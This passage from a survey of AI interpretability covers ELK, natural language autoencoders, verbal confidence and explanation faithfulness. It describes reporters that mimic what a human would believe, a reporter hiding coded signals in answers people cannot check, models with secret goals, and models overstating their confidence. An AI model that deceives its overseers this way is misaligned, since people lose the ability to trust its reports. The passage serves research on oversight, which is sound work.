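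The term $p(z \mid x_a)$ is how often a sender in situation $x_a$ sends the message $z$. For the agents' vectors, it comes from the agents' own policy. For English phrases, it comes from a model fitted to transcripts of people playing the game. The cost of translating $z$ as $z'$ is the average KL divergence between the two resulting beliefs:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \right]$$

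The translator chooses the phrase with the lowest cost.

Suppose the other car is equally likely to be on any of four roads, and its vector means that it is on the north road. The phrase "north road" has no penalty. "North or east road" has a penalty of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) because it leaves the listener with two possibilities, and a phrase that fits all four roads has a penalty of $\ln 4$ (about 1.39). "South road" has an infinite penalty because it makes the listener rule out the truth. Probabilities estimated from data are rarely zero, so in practice this penalty would be large but finite. The criterion therefore penalises falsehood most, and omission in proportion to how much information is missing.

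Ordinary machine translation would instead choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the vector. It could therefore choose a common filler such as "ok", even though the listener learns nothing from it.

The criterion does not include the listener's actions, but Andreas and colleagues proved that it limits how much reward the listener can lose through translation. In a simplified game, the listener receives one message and takes one action, always the one with the highest expected reward, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the translation scores at most $D$ on the criterion, the expected reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. By Pinsker's inequality, the two beliefs differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability they give to any event. That error can enter twice, once in valuing the action the listener should have taken and once in valuing the action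 they choose instead.

A cost of 0.005 therefore limits the loss to 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, which is the whole reward, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In the game with the hexagon, the most accurate translation, "many sides", fits two of the three shapes and has a cost of 0.69, so the guarantee doesn't prevent the wrong lever from being chosen.

For the driving game, the researchers recorded close to 400 games between pairs of paid volunteers, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. To test the translations, they showed a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and the listener picked the one the message came from. The English-speaking listener was a simple model whose choices matched those of real people 77 per cent of the time.

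| Direction | Random phrase | Most frequent phrase | Belief matching | Same language, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to (simulated) person | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 between people |
| Person to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 between agents |

Belief matching did best in both directions, but its score of 0.57 is not far above guessing. This is partly because the messages alone contain little information about the situation, since even people reading other people's messages would score only 0.77. People and agents may also have been using different strategies, in which case some of the vectors would have no matching English phrase in the collection. In play, agents that received translated human messages earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the most frequent phrase and 1.35 for a random one.

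A bigger obstacle to using this criterion on a language model is that calculating it requires a list of the situations a sender can be in and the probability of each message in each situation. The designers of a game can supply both, but nobody has such a list for the states of a language model, at least not in terms a person would understand.

### A reporter that says what a person would believe

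In the driving game, the researchers could always look up where the other car was. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a machine whose internal state contains facts that its trainers cannot look up. The problem is now usually called by the report's title, often shortened to ELK.

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor receives camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve a plan if the predicted footage looks good. But under some plans a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though the footage looks fine. A second component, the reporter, therefore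 reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and looks up which of these places it belongs to.
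- The human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. When the camera shows a picture of the diamond, it answers that the diamond is in the room.

Where people label the training cases correctly, what they would believe matches what is true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. The training data cannot separate them in those cases. Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 cases in 1,000, the simulator can reproduce all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator is penalised for its correct answers on those 10.

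Harder training cases would expose a reporter that simulates a human observer. One person could operate the vault and try to fool an observer, then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. A reporter that simulates the observer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would detect every trick a human operator can devise, and would still miss one that relies on physics people don't know. An operator with AI assistants could create harder cases. Christiano and colleagues argue that even these may not be hard enough, because training a network to predict may uncover facts more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people.

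Another remedy is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the simulator becomes simpler. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computing time more promising, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that this penalty would work with a suitable dataset.

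These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they find one coherent scenario in which it fails, however unlikely, so their arguments do not show that reporters usually become human simulators. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gives some evidence that milder cases are manageable. It fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and linear probes on the middle layers usually still recovered the right answer. This may be partly because a linear probe is too simple to contain a model of human judgement.

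Activation oracles have a similar problem. The labels for film reviews come from a dataset, so an oracle can score perfectly by recovering a review's words from the activations and classifying the review from those words, without reporting how the target model interpreted it. If the target model misinterpreted the review, an oracle that correctly reported the misinterpretation would score lower.

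Labels based on the target model's later behaviour avoid this penalty, because a model that misread the review will probably go on to write as if the misreading were true. But these labels reward correct predictions however they are reached, and if a model consistently misstates what it represents internally, the labels will contain the same misstatement.

### Rebuilding the activation

After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that would reward a reporter for answers useful to a second AI system. In the most common version, the second system has to guess the predictor's activations from those answers. NLAs were later trained with much the same reward.

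The centre objected that a reporter could encode extra information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people cannot settle. For example, if nobody can check what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can answer "yes" or "no" according to a code it shares with the second system. Removing variations in phrasing and requiring consistent answers would make this harder. But people may also be unable to settle whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as a signal too.

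For NLAs, it is possible to work out exactly what the reward depends on. Lek and colleagues do this for the usual setup, in which the activation $h$ and the reconstructor's guess $u$ both have length 1. Expanding the squared error gives

$$\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 - 2\, h \cdot u = 2 - 2\, h \cdot u$$

A verbalizer may give many activations the same description $z$. The reconstructor sees only $z$, so it has to make the same guess for all of them. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of those activations, called the conditional mean, the expected loss is $2 - 2\, \mu(z) \cdot u$. This is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, and the dot product then equals the length of $\mu(z)$:

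$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

If all the activations that share a description are identical, their mean has length 1 and the loss can reach 0. If they cancel out, the mean has length 0 and the loss is 2 whatever the reconstructor guesses. (If the guess may have any length, the best loss is $1 - \lVert \mu(z) \rVert^2$, which also depends only on the mean.)

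Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The table extends their example to other descriptions of an activation that points right.

| Description | Activations that receive it | Conditional mean | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right and left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right and up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
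| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |
| "Left", used only for right | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possible directions, but it gets no more reward than an empty description, because the two directions it leaves open, left and right, are opposite vectors that cancel when averaged. "Right or up" rules out just as many directions and removes most of the loss, because perpendicular vectors don't cancel. A true and useful description can therefore go unrewarded if the states it leaves open average to zero.

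The last row has worse implications for fidelity. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "left" when the activation points right, and "right" when it points left. The reconstructor can learn from its training examples that "left" stands for (1, 0), and the loss falls to 0. The reconstructor would fail only if the verbalizer used "left" for both directions. The objective penalises descriptions that fail to distinguish activations, but it doesn't penalise a description for being false, because the formula doesn't include what the words mean in English.

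An occasional false word is a different matter. If the reconstructor has learned that "left" means left, a single "left" for an activation that points right produces a guess in the opposite direction and a loss of 4, the largest possible. Now suppose the verbalizer swaps the two words in a fraction $p$ of cases. The activations that share a word then have a mean of length $|1 - 2p|$, so the best loss is

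$$2 - 2\,|1 - 2p|$$

The loss is 0 when the words are always correct, 0.4 when one in ten is wrong, 2 when half are wrong, and 0 again when all are wrong. The truthful code and the reversed code are equally good, but every mixture of them is worse. Training that begins close to either code will therefore tend to stay there. This could help explain why the starting descriptions had such a lasting effect in Zhang and Turner's experiment. Lek and colleagues report that their different starting points led to similar reconstruction accuracy but different degrees of plausibility.

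Real descriptions contain many claims, and a false one may hardly affect the loss. For example, one verbalizer invented three names for the singer Jonn Hart. If the activation encodes only that a person's full name comes next, "Kristopher Ellis" can convey this to the reconstructor as well as "some full name" can, so the loss doesn't favor the accurate phrase. An invented name could even produce a lower loss if the choice of name also conveys something else about the activation, such as the language of the text.

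Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, which deals with the "horizontal" problem. Their reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the original remains. It then has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise between them. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves to right and the error falls. Added up over noise levels, "horizontal" gains about $\ln 2$, or one bit, which is what halving the possibilities ought to be worth.

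This reward uses all the information a description gives about which activations are possible, and the system trained with it, Flow-NLA, confabulated less than ordinary NLAs in the researchers' tests. But a reconstructor could still learn the wrong meaning for a word, such as reading "vertical" as horizontal or "left" as right. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording.

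### Identifying an activation and telling true accounts from false ones

Denamganaï uses referential games to compare what an NLA is trained to do with what a person needs from it afterwards. In a referential game, a speaker sees something and sends a message about it to a listener. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games of this kind to show how a signal can get its meaning from convention alone.

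NLA training is a generative game, because the listener has to reconstruct the speaker's input. Oversight is a discriminative game, because a person reads the verbalizer's description and has to decide which of several accounts of the activation is true. Checking a single account is also discriminative, since the person is choosing between that account and its negation. The verbalizer never receives the rival accounts, and its training doesn't reward it for ruling them out.

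These games require different information. A description identifies an activation by distinguishing it from others. If it gets the topic, language and tone of a conversation right but the user's profession wrong, it may still fit its own activation far better than it fits any other. But a reader judging between two accounts of the same activation, one calling the user a nurse and the other a teacher, needs information about the user's profession.

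Denamganaï conjectures that an NLA can therefore be perfect at identification and useless for discrimination. The reasoning is that accounts of different activations differ in many words, while a true account and its closest false rival may differ in only one. Suppose the reconstructor responds smoothly to changes in the text, so that the angle between two reconstructions is at most a constant $L$ times the fraction of the text that changed:

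$$\angle\big(AR(c), AR(c')\big) \le L\, \delta_s(c, c')$$

If $L$ is 90 degrees, changing one token in a 500-token description can turn the reconstruction by at most 0.18 degrees. A false claim would then barely affect the reward. Real reconstructors may not be this smooth, since language models can respond strongly to a single word such as "not", so the assumption needs testing.

Denamganaï does not prove the conjecture. In its strongest form, the conjecture is that almost every optimal NLA fails at discrimination. Denamganaï suspects this form is false, because truth and good reconstruction may coincide for some kinds of data. The results of an experiment with one released NLA were consistent with the weaker forms.

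Rewarding truth alone is not enough, because whatever follows from a true account is also true. A verbalizer could replace "the user is a nurse" with "the user has a job", and eventually with a description that fits every activation. Denamganaï therefore defines the aim as choosing the most informative account that is true of the activation. Reconstruction partly rewards informativeness, because a description shared by every activation gets an FVE of 0, but it does not require the account to be true.

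Denamganaï suggests adding that requirement by also training the NLA to prefer true accounts to similar false ones. The transcript can be used to label claims as true or false only if they are about the conversation. Labelling claims about the model's plans or intentions would require solving the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed.

### What a successful reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld state the objection more generally. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but what the description says about the activation could still be false.

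Their invented description of a state that responds to words like "sorry" illustrates the gap. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words. If so, deleting the claim that the model is deciding to break bad news gently leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might also leave the score unchanged. The replacement can change the score only by moving the reconstructed vector.

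The same can happen when every word is true. Šekrst and Geld return to the model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and a reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score them equally. But only the first phrase helps a reader understand how the model reached "Austin". They compare this with Frege's distinction between the object an expression refers to and the way the expression presents it. In their view, reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right object, which is not enough for an explanation.

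Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nothing in their objective requires a description's meaning to be connected to the activation, but they argue that the rest of the procedure gives reason to trust NLAs. Because of the warm start and the style penalty, the verbalizer and reconstructor begin with a code based on ordinary English and stay close to it. As the example of left and right shows, training gives them no incentive to abandon a truthful code once they have one. The researchers also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in the descriptions' meaning and not in hidden patterns of wording. In their case studies, they checked the NLA's suggestions by other means, and they advise readers to look for recurring themes and treat the descriptions as hypotheses.

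This reply is good for claims about the input, because the warm-start summaries described passages that Claude had read, so their words began with roughly their normal meanings. It is weaker for claims about the target model's reasoning, which began as Claude's guesses and were never compared with what the target model was doing. The style penalty preserves bad guesses as well as good ones. Paraphrasing doesn't expose the bad ones, because a false statement is still false when reworded. For example, a verbalizer that wrote "left" for right would pass a paraphrase test, since "on the left-hand side" and the French "à gauche" preserve the reversal.

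Independent checks are the strongest part of the reply. Šekrst and Geld agree that such checks can support a description, but object that they are least available where people most want to use NLAs. Researchers can confirm a suspicion about faulty training data by finding the data. But if an NLA suggests that a released model has a secret goal, there may be no record of the goal to compare the description with.

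Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the parts of a description separately, so that readers can see which claims only identify a state and which describe what it does. An auditor could then edit a claim about what the state does and run both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstructed vector stays the same, the reconstruction score gives that claim no support. If the vector changes, the auditor can add the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activations and see whether the model's behavior matches the edited claim.

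## Comparison with known numbers

Some internal states are numbers whose meaning is already known, such as the probability a model gives its own answer, or the amount by which an applicant's income raised a credit score. Researchers can compare a description of such a state directly with the number, which they can't do with a description of an activation. This is the easiest test of a translation, but language models still fail it systematically.

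### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A language model's wording expresses a degree of confidence, through phrases such as "definitely" or "I think". Its internal confidence can be measured separately, either by the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer or by how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. Token probability can understate confidence when an answer can be worded in several ways. For a question about a birth year, "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them.

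Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used the second measure. They took a model's answer to a factual question and sampled 20 more. The confidence of a claim $A$, written $\mathrm{conf}(A)$, is the share of those 20 that do not contradict it. Its decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. For a response with $n$ claims,

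$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\left|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\right|$$

Suppose a model answers that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 new answers contradict it. The confidence is then 0.6. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean "60 per cent likely" scores 1. The score doesn't depend on whether Obama was born in 1961.

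A simple average of the scores would favor confident models, because a model that always sounds certain would get a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore averaged the scores within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands, so that a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of questions. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. With two prompts that asked for hedging, only 2 of 20 scores exceeded 0.6. The highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things, and it fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples of good hedging.

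Even a score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that worded every answer as fifty-fifty would score 0.75. It would be off by 0.25 on average across the bands, and its hedges would not show which answers were uncertain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the general point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that uniform hedging gives no information about any particular answer.

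Asking for a number instead of a phrase doesn't solve the problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence, token probability and accuracy on the same answers. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was right 15.7 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.783. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 94 per cent. Its token probabilities were also overconfident, with a smaller error of 0.497.

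Stated confidence can rise and fall with internal confidence and still be far too high. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) often found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. In other cases, the ratings bunched near 9 and 10, too close together to separate strong answers from weak ones. Prompting the model to reflect its internal probabilities was not enough to make its ratings follow them.

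The choice of internal measure affects some of these comparisons. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier studies disagree on whether stated confidence, token probability or agreement among samples best predicts correctness, and the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. This disagreement is about predicting correctness rather than about how accurately a model describes itself. If a model's stated confidence is 95 per cent but it contradicts itself in 8 of 20 attempts, it has misdescribed itself on any of these measures.

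### Where the signal is lost

A model's activations may hold better information about its confidence than its words do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations from just before it answers. The probes explained 39 per cent of the variance in the model's stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variance in a calibrated confidence score, one adjusted to match how often the model is right. The two predictions were largely independent, so stated confidence differs from the calibrated score by more than noise. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews several results of this kind and concludes that the model has the information but fails to express it in words. If so, a translator that reads activations could in principle report a model's uncertainty better than the model does when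 asked.

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that this problem is solvable, because a model needs only to match its words to a quantity it already computes. Recognising its own errors is much harder. In the studies they review, the chance that a model's confidence ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one is usually 70 to 85 per cent. In their simulation of a model at the low end of that range, reducing the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. They also warn that training could improve a model's scores without giving it better access to its own state, because the model could learn to imitate good hedging with a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare.

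The wording of a model's explanation affects how much readers trust its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with explanations written by language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

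### Feature attributions turned into prose

A language model that explains a feature attribution is given the numbers in its prompt, whereas a model that reports its confidence has to get the number from its own internal state. A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. SHAP, the most widely used method, averages each input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. Most loan applicants would struggle to use the resulting table of positive and negative contributions, so researchers have language models rewrite it as a short narrative.

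Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, score such narratives automatically. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the table and extracts what it claims about each feature. A program then compares the claims with the table and calculates three scores:

- Sign agreement is the share of features whose direction of influence is right.
- Rank agreement is the share of features in the right place in the order of importance, ignoring sign.
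- Value agreement is the share of stated feature values that are right. "Value" means the feature's own value, such as a debt of €8,000, and has nothing to do with its contribution to the prediction.

Suppose a credit model's table gives income +0.42, debt −0.31 and age +0.05, and the narrative reads, "Income raised the score most, then age, while debt lowered it slightly."

| Feature | Contribution | True rank | Rank in narrative | Sign in narrative |
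|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.42 | 1 | 1 | right |
| Debt | −0.31 | 2 | 3 | right |
| Age | +0.05 | 3 | 2 | right |

Sign agreement is 3 out of 3. Rank agreement is 1 out of 3, because the narrative swaps the ranks of two features. Value agreement is undefined, because the narrative doesn't give the applicant's income, debt or age.

None of the scores measures whether the word "slightly" is accurate. Debt moved the applicant's score about three quarters as much as income did, and six times as much as age. A narrative that ranked debt second but called its effect slight would get full marks for sign and rank, and an applicant who believed it might overlook the debt they most need to pay off.

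These scores also measure omission poorly, because a feature the narrative never mentions may drop out of the calculation. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, uses SHAP-mass coverage, roughly the share of the total contribution that belongs to features the narrative mentions. In the credit example, the contributions add up to 0.78, ignoring signs. A narrative that leaves out only age covers 94 per cent of that total, and one that leaves out only debt covers 60 per cent. NEURON's narratives averaged 94.2 per cent.

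These comparisons depend on the model that extracts the claims. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave it 60 narratives written from scrambled tables, and it found errors in every one. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people. Seven of those contained errors or ambiguous wording, so it wrongly flagged only one.

### When the table is counterintuitive

The four language models in that study got 96 to nearly 100 per cent of signs and 82 to 98 per cent of ranks right, while the human writers got 97 to 98 per cent of signs and 94 to 97 per cent of ranks right. These are good scores, but the tables mostly agreed with common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed the order of the contributions and flipped every sign, so that a table might show that scoring five goals hurt a team's chances of winning an award. Between 15 and 31 per cent of the signs in the models' narratives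 still matched the original tables, compared with the roughly 4 per cent expected if the models had followed the altered tables as well as they followed the originals. In the data on students, the sign that the models most often flipped back was the one for past failed classes. Doing so made their narratives right about the underlying classifier, but only because it happened to agree with common sense.

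Real tables can be counterintuitive too. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. Each narrative had to cover the three most important features.

| Model | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
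| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All the models copied values well, but they differed in how accurately they reported signs. In 86 per cent of sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models made this error for more than half of the helpful features, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

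In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. When all three top features favoured a student, so nothing in the table supported the bad outcome, two of the models produced explanations with made-up reasons, citing past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class.

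Error rates also differed between groups. Women in the employment data were about twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience, and GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Hiding protected attributes like sex and age didn't remove such differences, because the errors came from the other features. The stronger models showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups.

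A narrative can match its table of attribution scores perfectly and still misdescribe the classifier, because attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses sign and rank agreement to measure how far two methods differ. Checking the narrative against the classifier itself requires running the classifier again on changed inputs.

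### Explaining an agent's decisions

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, ran this kind of check on agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Crafter, a survival game. They trained three agents with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. Two agents may do the same thing in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain why either one did it.

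An explanation of an agent's decision can't be checked against a single number, but it implies predictions that can be tested. A language model reads the explanation and writes five tests, each with a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. The researchers make each change, run the agent and count how often it takes the predicted action.

Across 41 scenarios, explanations from language models without a dedicated checking stage scored between 0.14 and 0.18, even when the models had tools such as SHAP. A dashboard that displayed the tools' raw output scored 0.20. For fluency, however, the language models' explanations scored at least 0.96 and the dashboard scored 0.26.

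Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent before the user sees them. Suppose the draft says that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. Testing claims this way raised the score to 0.46. When a model only reflected on the same drafts and rewrote them, the score was 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without verification.

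More than half of the predictions still failed. The score also doesn't measure the share of true statements in an explanation, because each explanation gets its own tests, and an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests.

The same paper shows how a familiar task can hide a lack of fidelity. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. Both the model and the classifier had learned what usually predicts diabetes. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX's score hardly changed, but the unaided model's score fell (to 0.60 in the paper's table and 0.68 in its text).

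For agents built on language models, the available record is often a log of actions and tool outputs. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, convert the log into a structured report before any narrative is written. They divide the user's goal into separate requirements. At every step, the report records whether the agent behaves as if each requirement has been met and whether the log contains evidence that it has. The report must cite a specific log entry to mark a requirement as met.

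Suppose a user wants a hotel room under €100 with parking, and the agent books one after looking up only the price. The report would show that the agent treated both requirements as settled but had evidence only for the price. A language model then turns the report into a narrative, which notes that evidence about parking is missing. Human raters and language-model judges both found these narratives more faithful than ones written directly from the log. Such ratings are better evidence of faithfulness here than for descriptions of activations, because a rater can check the narrative against the log. But the log records only what the agent did and wrote, and a language model still has to judge from the agent's next action whether the agent considers a requirement settled.

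### Predicting a neuron's activations from its description

Another test is whether a reader can recover the known numbers from the text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) applied this test to single neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was most active, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and had to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The score was based on the correlation between predicted and real activations. Of more than 300,000 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most descriptions scored poorly.

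A description's score depends partly on the test passages, some of which were chosen because the neuron was very active on them. Suppose a neuron responds only to "Monday" and "Friday", and its description is "days of the week". If 100 tokens include a total of four Mondays and Fridays, plus one Tuesday, the description is wrong only about the Tuesday, and the correlation is 0.89. If 100 tokens include each day once, the description is wrong about five days, and the correlation falls to 0.52. Passages chosen for high activation will contain few of the other five days, so the same description scores higher on them.

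Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested some of the highest-scoring descriptions on text chosen to show whether the neuron responds to everything the description covers and to nothing else. They found high error rates, and when they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions suggested.

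This scoring method is stricter in one respect than the reconstruction used to train natural language autoencoders. The model that predicts the activations was not trained together with the model that writes the descriptions, so the two could not have developed a private code. A description that used "left" to mean "right" would therefore fail.

### Templates and checkers

The surest way to keep a description true to the numbers is to use a fixed template, which gives the translator no freedom. A template would render the credit example as "Income raised the score by 0.42. Debt lowered it by 0.31. Age raised it by 0.05." If the table and the code are correct, every sign, rank and size will be too, and producing the text takes very little computation. But a template covers only what its designer foresaw, which can leave out a great deal. For example, one that reports a chess engine's evaluation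 as "+0.8 for White" is always accurate but doesn't explain why White is ahead. People may also find such output hard to use. In *NEURON*'s evaluation, raw SHAP output scored 0.56 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.81 for the language model's narratives.

Another design lets a language model write freely and then checks the result. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a second model extracted the rank, sign and value claims from each narrative. A simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and the writing model received a list of errors to fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and extractor, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. More detailed instructions on how to fix the errors worked less well, leaving 8 or 9 narratives with errors. Adding an editor to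 improve the flow of the text lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets.

A narrative that passes this check has no errors of rank, sign or value that the extractor could find. The check doesn't cover a misleading "slightly" or an invented reason. In the main experiments, the same model also extracted the claims used to measure the improvement, so an error it overlooked during revision would probably also be missing from the results. The check adds at least one model call for every narrative, and two more for each revision.

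*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) restricts the language model further. It tests AI agents on 47 simulated cases in which a patient needs help from insurers, clinics and suppliers. An ordinary program, the engine, holds all the facts and determines what happens, whereas in many benchmarks a language model plays these parties and may invent facts. When an agent writes to a clinic, GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, matches the message to a fixed list of things the clinic can do or disclose. It does this twice, and a third time if the first two matches disagree. The engine then works out the result, Luna puts it into words, and a separate call to Luna checks the reply against the result.

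Nothing the language model makes up can therefore change the engine's records or the agent's grade, which depends only on those records. The wording of replies is less well protected, because the copy of the model that checks it may share the blind spots of the copy that wrote it. The check also comes too late to catch a misunderstood message. If Luna mistakes a request to reschedule an appointment for one to cancel it, the engine cancels the appointment, and the reply confirming the cancellation passes the check. Each exchange takes four or five model calls, whereas a single call could have played the clinic. Vasudevan and colleagues tested the matching step on messages from solutions they knew to work, but did not measure its accuracy on the runs they graded.

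## Tests with planted knowledge

Nobody can look up what an activation means, so researchers test translators by planting something in the target model. They train the model on an invented fact, a secret or a goal, run it on text that doesn't mention what they planted, and give the translator the activations. They then score the translator's report against what they planted.

A correct report may come from the input text or from the translator's own knowledge, as in the example of Alice's country, so a test has to rule out both sources. Some of the early evidence that verbalizers work came from tests that did not do so.

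### What the text alone can answer

Li and colleagues re-examined a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or position, the country a dish comes from, the company behind a product, or the constellation a star belongs to. An answer counts as correct if it appears in the first 20 tokens of output.

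The comparison included Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method, along with a control that received the text and the question but no activations. All used the same underlying model. The table gives their average accuracy over the six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
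| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and is scored as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the answer. The trained verbalizer beat the control on athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 to 0.76) but lost by more on the origins of dishes (0.45 to 0.58). The benchmark can't establish that a verbalizer gets anything from the activations that it couldn't get from the text, though one that answers correctly may well be reading them, because both copies of the model already store facts such as that Americans pay in dollars.

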